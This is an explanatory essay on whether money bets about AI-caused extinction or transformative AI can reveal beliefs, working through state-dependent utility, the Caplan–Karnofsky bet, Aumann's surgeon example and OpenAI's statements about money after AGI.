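# Can Money Be a Fair Stake in a Bet on Extinction or Transformative AI?

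## What is wrong with betting money on an event that could make money worthless?

People who disagree about the future sometimes bet money on it, and some economists have challenged those who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone to do the same. In the simplest such bet, a pessimist, who thinks this catastrophe is likely, and an optimist, who thinks it is unlikely, bet $100 on whether AI will have killed every human being by 1 January 2040. If people are still alive then, the pessimist pays the optimist $100. If AI has killed everyone, the optimist owes the pessimist $100 but both are dead, so the pessimist can lose money on the bet but can never enjoy winning it.

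A *stake* is what a party pays if it loses, and the *odds* are the ratio between the two stakes. Here each side stakes $100, which bettors call even odds. An optimist who staked $300 against the pessimist's $100 would be giving three to one. The *implied probability* is the probability of the event at which the bet would break even if money were worth the same in every outcome. It equals the pessimist's stake divided by the sum of the two stakes, which is 50% at even odds and 25% at three to one. *Settlement* is when the parties establish who won and the loser pays.

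A bet is *fair* if each side, going by its own beliefs, expects to gain or break even, whatever the true probability is. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 60%, an optimist puts it at 1%, and they bet $100 at even odds. If money kept its value whatever happened, the pessimist would expect to gain 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20, and the optimist 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $100 = $98. Both would gladly take this bet, or one at any other implied probability between 1% and 60%.

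The pessimist wins only if extinction happens, and the winnings are then worth nothing to a dead person. The expected value of the bet is therefore 0.6 × $0 − 0.4 × $100, a loss of $40. Even a pessimist who is 99% sure of extinction expects to lose $1. Raising the optimist's stake to a million dollars doesn't change this, because the winnings would still be worthless. Longer odds can compensate for a fall in the value of money only if it keeps some of its value.

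### Why forecasters want bets at all

The case for betting on extinction, rather than only arguing about it, is that risking money gives people a reason not to back claims they don't believe. A bet also has a date and a test, so one side eventually has to pay, whereas an argument can go on indefinitely. Tabarrok (2012) makes the first point in the title of *A bet is a tax on bullshit*. Bryan Caplan, an economist who often bets in public, defended the practice on the economics website Econlib (2013) as a very good way to discover what people really think and which of them is right.

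Tyler Cowen, another economist, feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan answered on Econlib (2009) that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. In *What a Bet Shows* he grants that someone who gives 1000:1 and loses a single bet may only have been foolish about the odds, and he rests his case instead on long records, such as his own 14 wins out of 14. This defence is awkward for extinction, because no pessimist can build up a record of winning bets on the end of the world.

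Even on ordinary events, a bet can mislead about what someone believes. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a post that relays an argument by the economics blogger Noah Smith, points out that this happens when the bet offsets a risk the person already carries. A wheat farmer might bet on a drought he thinks unlikely, as insurance, because the winnings would arrive in the year his crop failed. A bet on extinction does the opposite of insurance, taking money from the pessimist in the outcome where money is useful and promising it back in the outcome where it is not. Refusing such a bet is therefore very weak evidence about the person's sincerity.

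### Four ways for the winnings to fail

People often run together several versions of this objection. They have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

In the case of extinction, described above, nobody remains to pay or collect. The cause of extinction makes no difference, as Caplan remarked on Econlib (2017) about his own wager with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Caplan paid in advance. The pessimist can also lose by getting the date wrong. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay by a writer who does worry about AI catastrophe, imagines someone who bets that collapse will come between 2028 and 2030, loses when the economy booms instead, and pays the other side before the collapse comes in 2032. Someone who bet too early on an ordinary event could win the money back by betting on a later date, but the winnings from a second bet on collapse could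 still be worthless or impossible to collect.

In a *collapse*, people survive but lose the currency, the banks or the courts. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause one. The same essay describes a winner whose profits are in a currency that has collapsed too, and who has to find the debtor without working banks or communications. These problems can occur separately. A winner who finds the loser may be paid in worthless notes, and even if the notes would still buy bread, there may be no court in which to claim them. Survivors would still badly want food, fuel and medicine, so a bet that paid in those things could be worth more to them than it would have been before the collapse.

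Even without a disaster, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might bring *abundance*, making everyone so rich that the sum at stake hardly matters. Someone who lives on $50,000 a year and wins $100 has gained 0.2% of a year's income. If the same person's income has risen to $5 million at the same prices by the time the bet settles, the gain is 0.002%. The bet is paid in full, but the winner and the loser barely notice. This is partly why the bet is unfair. The person who predicted the transformation risked $100 when it was still worth something, while the doubter would have to pay $100 only once he was rich.

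The strength of this objection depends on how sure the believer is of doom or utopia. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes AI becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. A commenter on its Effective Altruism Forum page offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving so soon. The commenter conceded that the offer does not work for people who think doom or utopia is certain soon after AI reaches human level, and called that a "super extreme view". The commenter was right to make an exception only for them, because anyone who gives real weight to outcomes in between, where AI is powerful but people still need money, has some use for the winnings in those outcomes.

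The *point of no return* differs most from the other versions because money keeps its value and can still be spent. Kokotajlo described it in *How can I bet on short timelines?* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong; "short timelines" are forecasts that very powerful AI will come soon. He gave roughly even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030, and asked whether he could usefully bet against people who expected it later. But he wrote that "Money is only valuable to me prior to the point of no return", so a bet that paid off afterwards was worth almost nothing to him.

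Kokotajlo had defined the term in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. It is the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much, which could be years before any AI holds power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals who cannot be persuaded in time are about to release their own. In another, weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down is too strong. A reader objected that no such date exists in the world itself, since whether a falling ball can still be stopped depends on how strong your net is. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had always meant the date to be relative to a group of people and what they can do. He also allowed that influence might be lost gradually over several years.

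The reader's point means that this form of the objection depends on what the bettor wants money for. Two pessimists with identical forecasts can place very different values on $100 in 2035 if one wants to fund research and the other wants a holiday. Another reader asked Kokotajlo whether he would still want money for himself and the people he loved if the decline after the point of no return were slow. He answered that he would probably get by, since he was unlikely to have spent everything by then. That is a reasonable answer from someone with savings and a mission, but it does not apply to every pessimist. Bets on the economy are also hard to make worthwhile for him, because he argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world output starts to grow noticeably faster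 than usual. A bet that settled on a jump in growth might therefore pay him too late, even if the world were still intact.

### Cannot pay, or cannot use the payment

These bets can fail because the loser cannot pay or because the winner cannot use the money. People in business have long had ways to handle the first problem. The parties can place both stakes in escrow, meaning that a third party holds them, or the loser can pledge property as security. If the $100 is already in escrow, the winner can still be paid even if the optimist goes bankrupt in 2039.

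None of that helps a winner who cannot use the payment. Escrow is no use to a winner who has died. In the case of abundance, the loser can pay more easily than ever, but $100 matters little to a winner who is now a millionaire. The parties can instead change when the money moves, stake something other than money, or, where money keeps some of its value, change how much the winner receives. Collapse usually makes a payment both hard to collect and hard to use, so a remedy has to address both problems. For example, silver coins in a vault might still buy food, but only if the winner can get to the vault.

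Fixing one fault can introduce the other. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan calls betting on the end of the world easy, provided that the optimist pays the pessimist at the start and gets back a larger sum if the world survives. The pessimist then has the money while it is still useful. But the optimist is now a lender, and the pessimist, who expected to be dead by the repayment date, may not have kept enough to repay him.

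Kokotajlo thought that even this arrangement did not work for him. When a reader suggested that he take $100 at once and return $1,000 in 2035, he replied that he had already made a bet of that sort and that a cheap loan was strictly better, since he could borrow $100 and repay something like $130. Over fifteen years, the reader's terms amount to about 17% interest a year, and the loan's to less than 2%. Andy Jones, who also answered the post, pointed out that banks lend people little more than the value of the property they can pledge, so a pessimist who wants a large sum quickly runs out of cheap credit. The commenter with the $10,000 offer concluded that a pessimist should borrow from the bank until another loan is no longer worth having, and then take the bet as well. This answers the comparison with a loan, but not Kokotajlo's other complaint. He said he was short of knowledge and of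 capable people who shared his aims, not of money, and he doubted that he could buy either.

### The optimist's easy position

Someone who bets *against* extinction has none of these worries, because they collect in the world where money works and owe money only in a world where nobody can ask for it. In the $100 bet, an optimist who puts extinction at 1% expects to gain $99, but even a person who puts it at 90% would expect to gain 0.1 × $100 = $10 by taking the optimist's side. At any odds, anyone who isn't certain of extinction can expect to gain money by betting against it. An onlooker therefore learns nothing about either party from the simple bet, since a sincere pessimist would be unwise to accept it and someone terrified of extinction would still be wise to take the optimist's side.

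*Remembering Art Cashin* (2024) retells a story that Cashin, who worked for decades on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, used to tell about the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. After hearing a rumour that Russian rockets were in the air, he tried to sell the market and failed. He then ran to a nearby bar, where an older trader called Jack told him to buy when the missiles fly. If he was wrong, Jack said, "the trade will never clear" (the money and shares will never change hands), because everyone will be dead. The story is probably embellished, since Cashin said he was eighteen at the time, but he died at 83 in December 2024 and so must have been at least twenty. Jack's reasoning is sound for annihilation, but it is poor advice for a limited war, after which the buyer might be alive, short of cash and holding shares in ruined companies.

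Share prices that month fit Jack's logic, but they do not establish that traders followed it. In *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, Burdekin and Siklos (2022) studied the American, Canadian and Mexican markets during the crisis. They found a significant break in American prices on 23 October, the day after President Kennedy's television address, but the fall that day was smaller than some one-day falls earlier that year. When they looked only at the worst 1% of returns, rising uncertainty in the United States had a significant negative effect in all three countries. Traders may simply have thought a nuclear exchange very unlikely. Burdekin and Siklos lean toward this explanation, though they also doubt that markets can put a price on something so final. It is hard to tell from prices alone whether traders thought this or reasoned as Jack did, because a trader who reasons like Jack will sell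 for fear of a recession or a small war but has no reason to sell for fear of the end of the world, however likely it seems.

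## How do fair odds change when money is worth less to the winner?

In a collapse or a boom, unlike an extinction, the winner is alive and money usually keeps some of its value. Better odds can then make up for the value it has lost.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a bettor gives an event probability p, and wins W if it happens but loses L if it does not. The *marginal utility* of money is how much one more dollar is worth to a person in given circumstances. Let k be the bettor's marginal utility of money if the event happens, divided by their marginal utility if it does not. When k is 0.5, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the bettor if the event happens as it is if the event does not.

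The bet breaks even when the expected gain, with each dollar of winnings counted at k, equals the expected loss:

p × k × W = (1 − p) × L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × W gives L / W = pk / (1 − p). At the break-even point the implied probability, L / (L + W), therefore equals:

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

With k at 1 this is just p, and the bettor should accept any implied probability below what they believe. A lower k pulls the break-even point below the belief. For someone who thinks the event has a 20% chance, the results are:

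| k | Break-even implied probability | Winnings needed for each $100 staked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $400 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | $800 |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | $4,000 |
| 0 | 0 | no sum is enough |

The rule is simpler in odds, because k multiplies them. A 20% chance is odds of one to four, and a k of 0.5 turns these into one to eight. If money will be worth a tenth as much, the winnings have to be ten times as large. This works for any k above zero, however small, but if k is zero, no winnings are large enough.

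The same formula gives the optimist's break-even point, since the optimist pays in the outcome where money is worth less. Suppose the pessimist puts an event at 60%, the optimist puts it at 1%, and k is 0.1 for both. The pessimist then gains at any implied probability below 13%, and the optimist gains at any above 0.1%, so both would welcome a bet between those two figures. Such a range exists whenever they share the same k and it is above zero, because multiplying both sets of odds by the same number keeps the pessimist's higher than the optimist's. Expecting money to lose nine tenths of its value therefore gives the pessimist good reason to demand better odds, but not to refuse every bet.

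If k is 0.1, a person who breaks even at an implied probability of 5% believes the event has about a 34% chance of happening. An onlooker can therefore easily misread a bet settled at 5% as agreement on a rather low forecast.

Very long odds become impractical well before k reaches zero. With k at 0.001, the bettor in the table would need $400,000 for a stake of $100, and few optimists could promise that much. Even $400,000 might be too little, because the formula assumes the bet is too small to change what a dollar is worth to the bettor, and the last of those dollars would probably do the winner less good than the first.

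### The Caplan–Karnofsky bet

Bryan Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on the future of the world economy. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but is undecided whether for better or worse. Caplan expects nothing dramatic any time soon. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real gross world product (everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation) is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They adjust both sums for consumer prices, and the loser must pay within three months of the result becoming clear. Caplan judges the result himself, but Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that world product crossed either threshold.

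Karnofsky stakes $1,000 against $5,000, so the implied probability of winning is 1,000 / 6,000, or 16.7%. He breaks even at that probability only if k is 1. But he wins only if the world becomes much richer or much poorer, and he is likely to become richer or poorer with it.

Economists often assume *logarithmic utility*, under which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Suppose this is true of Karnofsky and his consumption is proportional to world product. If world product will either quadruple or stay at its 2024 level, k is 1/4. If it will either halve or stay at that level, k is 2. He stands to win five times his stake, so the break-even formula gives p = 1 / (1 + 5k). To break even, he must therefore give the boom a probability of 44.4%, but the collapse only 9.1%.

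The assumption that world product would otherwise stand still for twenty years is unrealistic. If it would have grown by 3% a year, it would reach about 1.8 times its 2024 level by 2044, and a dollar would be worth less to Karnofsky even if he lost. This raises k in both cases:

| How Karnofsky could win | Break-even belief, no growth otherwise | Break-even belief, 3% growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|
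| Only by a boom | 44.4% | 30.7% |
| Only by a collapse | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| By either, equally likely | 15.1% | 9.0% |

Combining a boom and a collapse in one bet was clever, whether or not the bettors intended the effect. The dollars Karnofsky would win in a collapse are worth more to him, which offsets the low value to him of dollars won in a boom. In the no-growth case, the two effects cancel exactly if he thinks the boom accounts for four sevenths of his chance of winning, and 16.7% is then the right figure after all.

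These numbers depend on several other simplifying assumptions: that $5,000 is small beside Karnofsky's yearly consumption, that he wants the money for himself, that the world's population stays the same, and that he owns nothing, such as shares in AI companies, that would make him richer than the average person in a boom. They also depend on world product being exactly at one of the two lines when he collects. Prompt payment makes this more reasonable, but if world product grew to a hundred times its 2024 level before Caplan paid, Karnofsky would have needed to be 95% confident to break even. The timing of payment also matters, because Karnofsky might collect early and Caplan cannot collect before the end of 2044.

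The bet adjusts for consumer prices, which protects the winner against inflation, but no price index can correct for the fall in k when a boom makes the winner rich. The bettors also agreed that Caplan should count "weird" production, such as AI systems building things in outer space that no human buys or uses. Measured world product could then quadruple while Karnofsky lived much as he does now, with k close to 1. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is known, neither owes the other anything, so Karnofsky should leave extinction out of the calculation and judge the odds by what he expects if both of them live.

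Caplan's acceptance of the bet is weaker evidence of what he believes than the odds suggest. If a boom were the only way he could lose, and his consumption also moved with world product, he would expect to gain from the bet as long as he put the probability of a boom below 44.4%, rather than below 16.7%. It is disputed whether money would be worth that much less after such a boom, but the terms of the bet alone are not enough to establish what either man believes.

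### The man who bets on his wife's operation

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by the choices they make when the outcome depends on it. He saw that this would go wrong if the person cared about the event itself, so he began with *ethically neutral* propositions. According to Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Ramsey's own usage counts an event as ethically neutral if the person does not mind whether it happens. Extinction is very far from neutral in this sense, so a bet on it has the problem Ramsey was trying to avoid.

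Some of Ramsey's successors test for neutrality by behaviour alone. They conclude that a person gives an event a probability of one half if the person is just as happy to receive a prize when the event happens as when it does not. But Baccelli points out that someone would also pass this test if they gave the event one chance in three and money were worth twice as much to them if it happened. The test works only if money has equal value in both cases, which is what it was supposed to establish.

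The statistician Leonard Savage built the best-known theory of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if a person's preferences between uncertain options obey certain rules, the person chooses as if they had definite probabilities and maximised expected utility. In his system, a consequence such as receiving $50 has the same value in every possible state of the world. Robert Aumann questioned this in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987, using the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill.

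Baccelli (2015) treats the case most fully in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, where the man is called Mr. Smith. His wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon, so his opinion is informed, and a decision theorist tries to learn it by letting him bet on the result. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but if she dies he will enjoy everything half as much, so k for her death is 1/2. The formula gives a break-even implied probability of 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, for her death. The theorist concludes that Mr. Smith thinks his wife has a two-thirds chance of surviving, when he actually thinks it is one half.

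In another version, nothing will matter to Mr. Smith if his wife dies. Here k is 0, so he will not risk a cent on her death at any odds, and the theorist records that he considers her death impossible. Baccelli describes an election expert who expects a candidate to win but thinks his victory would be so disastrous for her country that she would not care about any winnings. Anyone who took her refusal to bet on him as a forecast would be badly misled. A person who expects extinction can refuse to bet on it for the same reason.

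The value of money can also change in a way that no single k describes. In a third version, Mr. Smith would become cautious after his wife's death, which Baccelli represents by valuing money at its square root if she dies. Mr. Smith can bet either on her death, which he puts at 50%, or on an event in which she recovers, which he puts at 10%. For a prize of $100 he bets on the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9 he bets on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. If his willingness to bet measured his beliefs, he would find her death less likely than the other event when the prize is large and more likely when it is small.

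Savage replied that Aumann had described the consequences too loosely. Mr. Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and each can keep a fixed value if the theorist treats them as different consequences. But Savage's method also needs options that yield the same consequence in every state. One of these would give Mr. Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in the state where it failed. Baccelli objects to these impossible options, and adds that the reply would remove every case in which the value of money depends on circumstances, including ordinary ones. Insurance economists, for example, routinely assume that money is worth more or less to people depending on their health.

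*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) gives a more everyday example of the first fault. A traveller chooses to fly to a nearby city, and the airline may cancel the flight. Savage's assumption requires the traveller to put a value on having arrived by plane even in the state where the plane never left. Gaifman and Liu prove that a version of the theory for choices with finitely many outcomes needs only two consequences that could occur in every state, whereas Savage needs every consequence to be like this. Their version is more realistic, but it still gives each consequence the same value in every state where it occurs, so it does not answer Aumann's objection. In a bet on extinction, Savage's reply would require the pessimist to put a value on being alive with $100 in a world where everyone is dead.

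### Why no series of bets can settle it

One might hope that a patient observer could separate belief from the value of money by offering enough different bets. Baccelli gives a short proof that this cannot work for a person who maximises expected utility. Suppose the person gives the possible states the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, all above zero, and values whatever a bet pays in state i at u(xᵢ). Pick any other set of probabilities q₁ to qₙ, also all above zero, and define a new value for money in each state, uᵢ(x) = (pᵢ / qᵢ) × u(x). Then:

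p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)
= q₁u₁(x₁) + … + qₙuₙ(xₙ)

Each qᵢ cancels, so every bet has the same expected utility on both lines. Someone who holds the first set of beliefs, and for whom money is always worth the same, will therefore accept and refuse the same bets as someone who holds the second set, and for whom the value of money varies. Since q could be chosen freely, the bets are consistent with any set of beliefs that gives every outcome some probability.

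With two outcomes, the result follows from the break-even formula. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and has a k of 1 will take small bets on it at any implied probability below 20%. So will someone who gives it a 50% chance and has a k of 1/4, or a 71% chance and a k of 0.1. If all three post their bets publicly, they will appear to agree on the event's probability.

When money may be worth less to the winner, we can infer very little about people's beliefs from their bets. Someone willing to bet on an event at some odds must think it possible, but someone who refuses at all odds may either think it impossible or have no use for the winnings. Baccelli shows that Savage's framework cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

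A defender of betting could argue for the simpler description, in which money always has the same value, because it predicts the person's behaviour equally well. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict behaviour, such as a trader guessing what others will buy. The trader can even work with the product of the two quantities without separating them, as some decision theorists have proposed. But Mrs. Smith wants to know how likely she is to survive, and doesn't care how her husband will bet in future. Like her, people who follow bets about AI usually want the expert's opinion of the event.

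### Dollars and yen

The same ambiguity arises when nothing sad or frightening is at stake. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane illustrated it with a person who can bet in dollars or yen. There are three possible states of the world, and a dollar buys 100 yen in the first, 125 in the second and 150 in the third.

Suppose the person is indifferent between a dollar in the first state, a dollar in the second and a dollar in the third. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every state will infer a probability of 1/3 for each. In yen, the same payments are 100 in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. An observer who assumes instead that a yen is worth the same in every state will infer that the person thinks the first state is the most likely, because the smallest payment is enough there. The inferred probabilities are proportional to 1/100,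 1/125 and 1/150, which gives 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37, or about 41%, 32% and 27%.

The two sets of probabilities differ because the observers made different assumptions about which currency has the same value to the person in every state. Both observers' arithmetic is correct and the person has been consistent, but no bet in either currency can show which assumption is right. Both assumptions may be wrong, since both currencies could be worth more to the person in the first state, for instance if they lose their job in that state.

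*When No Price Is Right* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2022) allows the value of money to vary between states of the world, partly because exchange rates can do so in finance. The choice of dollars also affects the break-even odds in a bet on transformative AI. If the two sides staked shares of world income instead, a payment after a fourfold boom would be four times as large in real terms, and the odds at which they break even would change even if they hadn't changed their minds about anything.

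### Betting without disagreeing

Two people can take opposite sides of a bet even if they agree on how likely the event is. For example, a translator and an investor might both put the chance that AI transforms the economy by some date at 20%. If it did, the translator would lose most of her work, while the investor, who holds shares in AI companies, would become rich. A dollar would be worth twice as much to the translator if the transformation happened as if it didn't, and half as much to the investor.

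The translator gains by betting on the transformation at any implied probability below 33.3%, and the investor gains by betting against it at any implied probability above 11.1%. Suppose they settle on 20%, with the translator staking $100 against the investor's $400. Each expects to break even in dollars. But a dollar after the transformation is worth a different amount to each of them. Measured in units of what a dollar is worth to them without the transformation, the translator's expected gain is 0.2 × 2 × 400 − 0.8 × 100 = 80, and the investor's is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 400 = 40. The translator has bought insurance from the investor. Someone who assumed that bets reveal beliefs would think she expects the transformation and he doubts it, though both give it a 20% chance.

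Such a bet is a *hedge*, like the wheat farmer's bet on a drought. The stake need not be large, or even financial. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who had spent years studying black holes, bet against their existence so that he would at least have the consolation of winning if they turned out not to exist.

Differences in k can also prevent a bet between people who strongly disagree. Suppose a pessimist thinks an event is 60% likely and has a k of 0.01, perhaps because she wants money only for work that must be done beforehand. An optimist thinks it is 1% likely and has a k of 2, because he would be in trouble if it happened. She will bet on the event only at an implied probability below about 1.5%, and he will bet against it only at one above about 2%. No odds suit them both, although she thinks the event is sixty times as likely as he does. Their failure to bet is therefore not evidence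 that either is insincere.

A large market can remove most of this effect when the event affects few people. If some people pay too much for a hedge against a fire or a bad harvest, others can profit by taking the other side, as insurers do, because a dollar is worth the same to them either way. But a worldwide boom or collapse would change the value of money for nearly everybody at once, often in the same direction, so there may be few unaffected people to take the other side. Economists call the probability they read from a market price, assuming that money has constant value, a *risk-neutral probability*. Like the implied probability of a bet, it mixes belief with the value of money.

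### What other evidence would help

To infer a person's belief from a bet, an observer needs evidence about k that does not come from the bet. Baccelli favours an approach that the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler developed, in which the person also ranks imaginary lotteries. Each lottery states the probabilities of different combinations of money and state of the world, so the person's own beliefs about the state do not affect the ranking.

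The theorist might ask Mr. Smith to imagine that a fair coin decides his wife's fate, so that she lives on heads and dies on tails. He then compares two lotteries on the coin. The first pays him $50 only if she lives, and the second pays him $100 only if she dies. The Mr. Smith who would enjoy everything half as much is indifferent between them, which shows that k is 1/2. His real bets broke even at odds of one to two on her death. Dividing these odds by k gives one to one, which corresponds to his true belief of 50%.

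Such questions would be no harder to ask about a bet on AI. Karnofsky could imagine a coin that comes up heads if world product quadruples and tails if it does not, and consider whether he would rather have an extra $1,000 on heads or an extra $250 on tails. If he is indifferent, k is 1/4. Bettors could publish their answers with their odds, and readers could correct the implied probabilities. Readers would have to trust these answers, though, because there is no penalty for giving a false one.

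The method's main weakness, more fundamental than the risk of lying, is that it relies on preferences that no real choice could reveal. Lotteries that all give Mrs. Smith the same chance of survival are not enough to determine her husband's beliefs uniquely. He must also compare lotteries that give her different chances, even "$100 and the operation has succeeded", where she is certain to survive, with "$0 and the operation has failed", where she is certain to die. He can have a preference between these, but nobody could offer him the choice. Baccelli accepts this limitation and argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the person cannot influence the event. Economists who admit only observed choices as evidence will find this hard to accept, since the point of betting was to avoid relying on what people say.

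When people can influence an event, what they do to make it more or less likely is another kind of evidence of how much they care about it. But their influence also makes their bets harder to interpret. In an example from the economist Jacques Drèze, an archer who is offered $100 if he misses the target may miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how good he thinks his aim is. Drèze and others have built theories that use people's efforts to influence events to separate belief from value. These theories do not help with Mr. Smith, who has no part in the operation, and they would help little with most people who bet on AI.

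In his later paper Baccelli disputes the view, common among decision theorists, that choices can identify beliefs only when people have such influence. He argues that the problem is less severe for people who do not maximise expected utility. Some people, for example, have no single probability for an event and judge each option by the least favourable of several estimates. The proof that bets fit any set of beliefs relies on averaging over one fixed set of probabilities, so it does not directly apply to them. Baccelli does not claim that this rescues the betting method, only that the problem is more complex than it seemed. The economist Elias Tsakas has since proposed recovering beliefs from bets on a related event in which the person has no stake.

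Extinction remains the hardest case for all the methods that Baccelli examines. If the pessimist's answers about imaginary lotteries show that money would be worth nothing to them after the event, an observer learns that their refusal to bet is no sign of disbelief. That would also clear the election expert of the charge of not believing her own forecast. But the observer still cannot tell whether the pessimist puts extinction at 1% or at 90%, because any probability multiplied by a k of zero is zero. Baccelli reports no significant progress on such events from the other approaches either.

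## Would money lose its value after transformative AI?

Bettors need an estimate of k to correct their odds for it, but forecasters disagree even about whether k would be above or below 1 after a transformation. Some expect money to matter very little after *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do. Others expect it to matter more than ever, though the two groups are often talking about different things.

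### Four things "money" can mean

The claim that money will lose its value may be about the currency itself, which people might stop accepting after a collapse. But a currency can also disappear harmlessly, as the German mark did when its holders exchanged it for euros at a fixed rate.

The worry may instead be about what a dollar buys. The parties can correct for a general rise in prices by adjusting the stakes for inflation, as Caplan and Karnofsky did. But AI would probably change prices unevenly, for example by making translations nearly free and beach houses more expensive.

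Some people who say money would lose its value mean financial wealth, such as shares, bonds and houses. AI could enrich the owner of a data centre and ruin the owner of an office block without changing what a dollar buys.

Or the claim may be about how much one more dollar matters to its owner, which k measures. If a bet is small and the loser pays in full in inflation-adjusted dollars, k is the only thing left to correct for. The bettor's wealth affects such a bet indirectly, through k. Capital can therefore become worth more while an extra dollar matters less to the person who owns it. For example, an investor whose income from shares rises tenfold will care less about winning $100 because she is richer.

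### OpenAI's warning to investors

The best-known statement of doubt about money's future value comes from OpenAI. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes the operating agreement of the OpenAI company in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The agreement advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI described the agreement on a web page updated on 28 June 2023, according to *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter about the company's restructuring. The page said that every investor and employee was subject to the agreement.

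OpenAI seems to have added the warning about money later. When OpenAI (2019) first took outside investment, it explained that its paperwork for investors and employees began with a big purple box. Aprill and colleagues reproduce the text, which includes a warning that the partnership may never make a profit but nothing about the future of money. OpenAI also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI would have had little reason to decide who should get the excess if it had been confident that money would soon be useless.

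The agreement said only that the role of money is hard to know, not that money will have none. It also said that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try, which is enough to explain why investors might not get their money back. The German technology site heise read too much into the warning when, in *Investments are donations*, it gave the uncertain role of money as the reason.

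The warning is missing from the current version of OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the reorganisation of 28 October 2025. All shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It will receive significantly more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, a term that would be worth little if money no longer mattered by 2040. But these changes don't show that OpenAI has changed its mind about money. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was dropping the cap because the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense once there were many AGI companies.

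Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also spoken as if wealth after AGI would be well worth having. In an undated remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach. He thought that one group of investors clearly should not own that. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing (InvestmentNews, *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don't expect market debut to be imminent*, 2026). A company can doubt that money will keep its value and still need a great deal of it now, so OpenAI's fundraising is weak evidence either way.

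### Why money might matter less

If AI kills everyone, k is zero. If people survive, they might still lose what they own. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a post on LessWrong, compares investors after AGI with the French nobles, whose property revolutionaries took by force. Its author worries that a few insiders could instead make the law and the financial system so complicated that everyone else loses their property through due process. The author expects capital to matter more after AGI, but warns that its present owners may not keep it.

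Seizure of property can raise or lower the value of a bet. If the new rulers confiscate the winnings, the winner gets nothing. But if they take her house and savings and let her keep the winnings, she is poor, so $100 matters more to her than before.

The currency could also fail while other property survives. The blogger L Rudolf L (2024) thinks this unlikely unless a single AI plans the whole economy. He argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that many parties trading with each other need prices, and that even enormously abundant resources are finite and have to be allocated. A reader replied that traders might need prices without needing dollars. AI systems would have an obvious use for a nuclear power plant, but no obvious reason to give resources to someone who merely holds a government's currency. This is a good reason to distinguish cash from property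 such as power plants, which matters here because bets normally pay cash.

Abundance would lower k even if property and currency both survived. L Rudolf L calculates how little generosity it would take to make everyone comfortable. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people in other countries, their wealth would have to double 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, before the gift could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take 160 years if their wealth doubled every ten years, or four years if it doubled every three months, as some people imagine after AGI.

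Someone that rich may have little use for more money. A reader of L Rudolf L's essay argued that living in a nice house rather than a cheap flat makes a real difference to a person's life, but that owning a whole planet with superintelligent servants would hardly be better than owning half of one. Others replied that this depends on what is for sale. One said he would want the other half of the planet if its energy could keep him alive twice as long. Another expected people to buy greater intelligence, better health and more energy, and thought a present-day billionaire might give up everything for a modest amount of these. If such things were sold and stayed expensive, a rich person could still badly want another dollar. Economists' usual assumptions about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to a person may not hold for goods that nobody has yet been able to buy.

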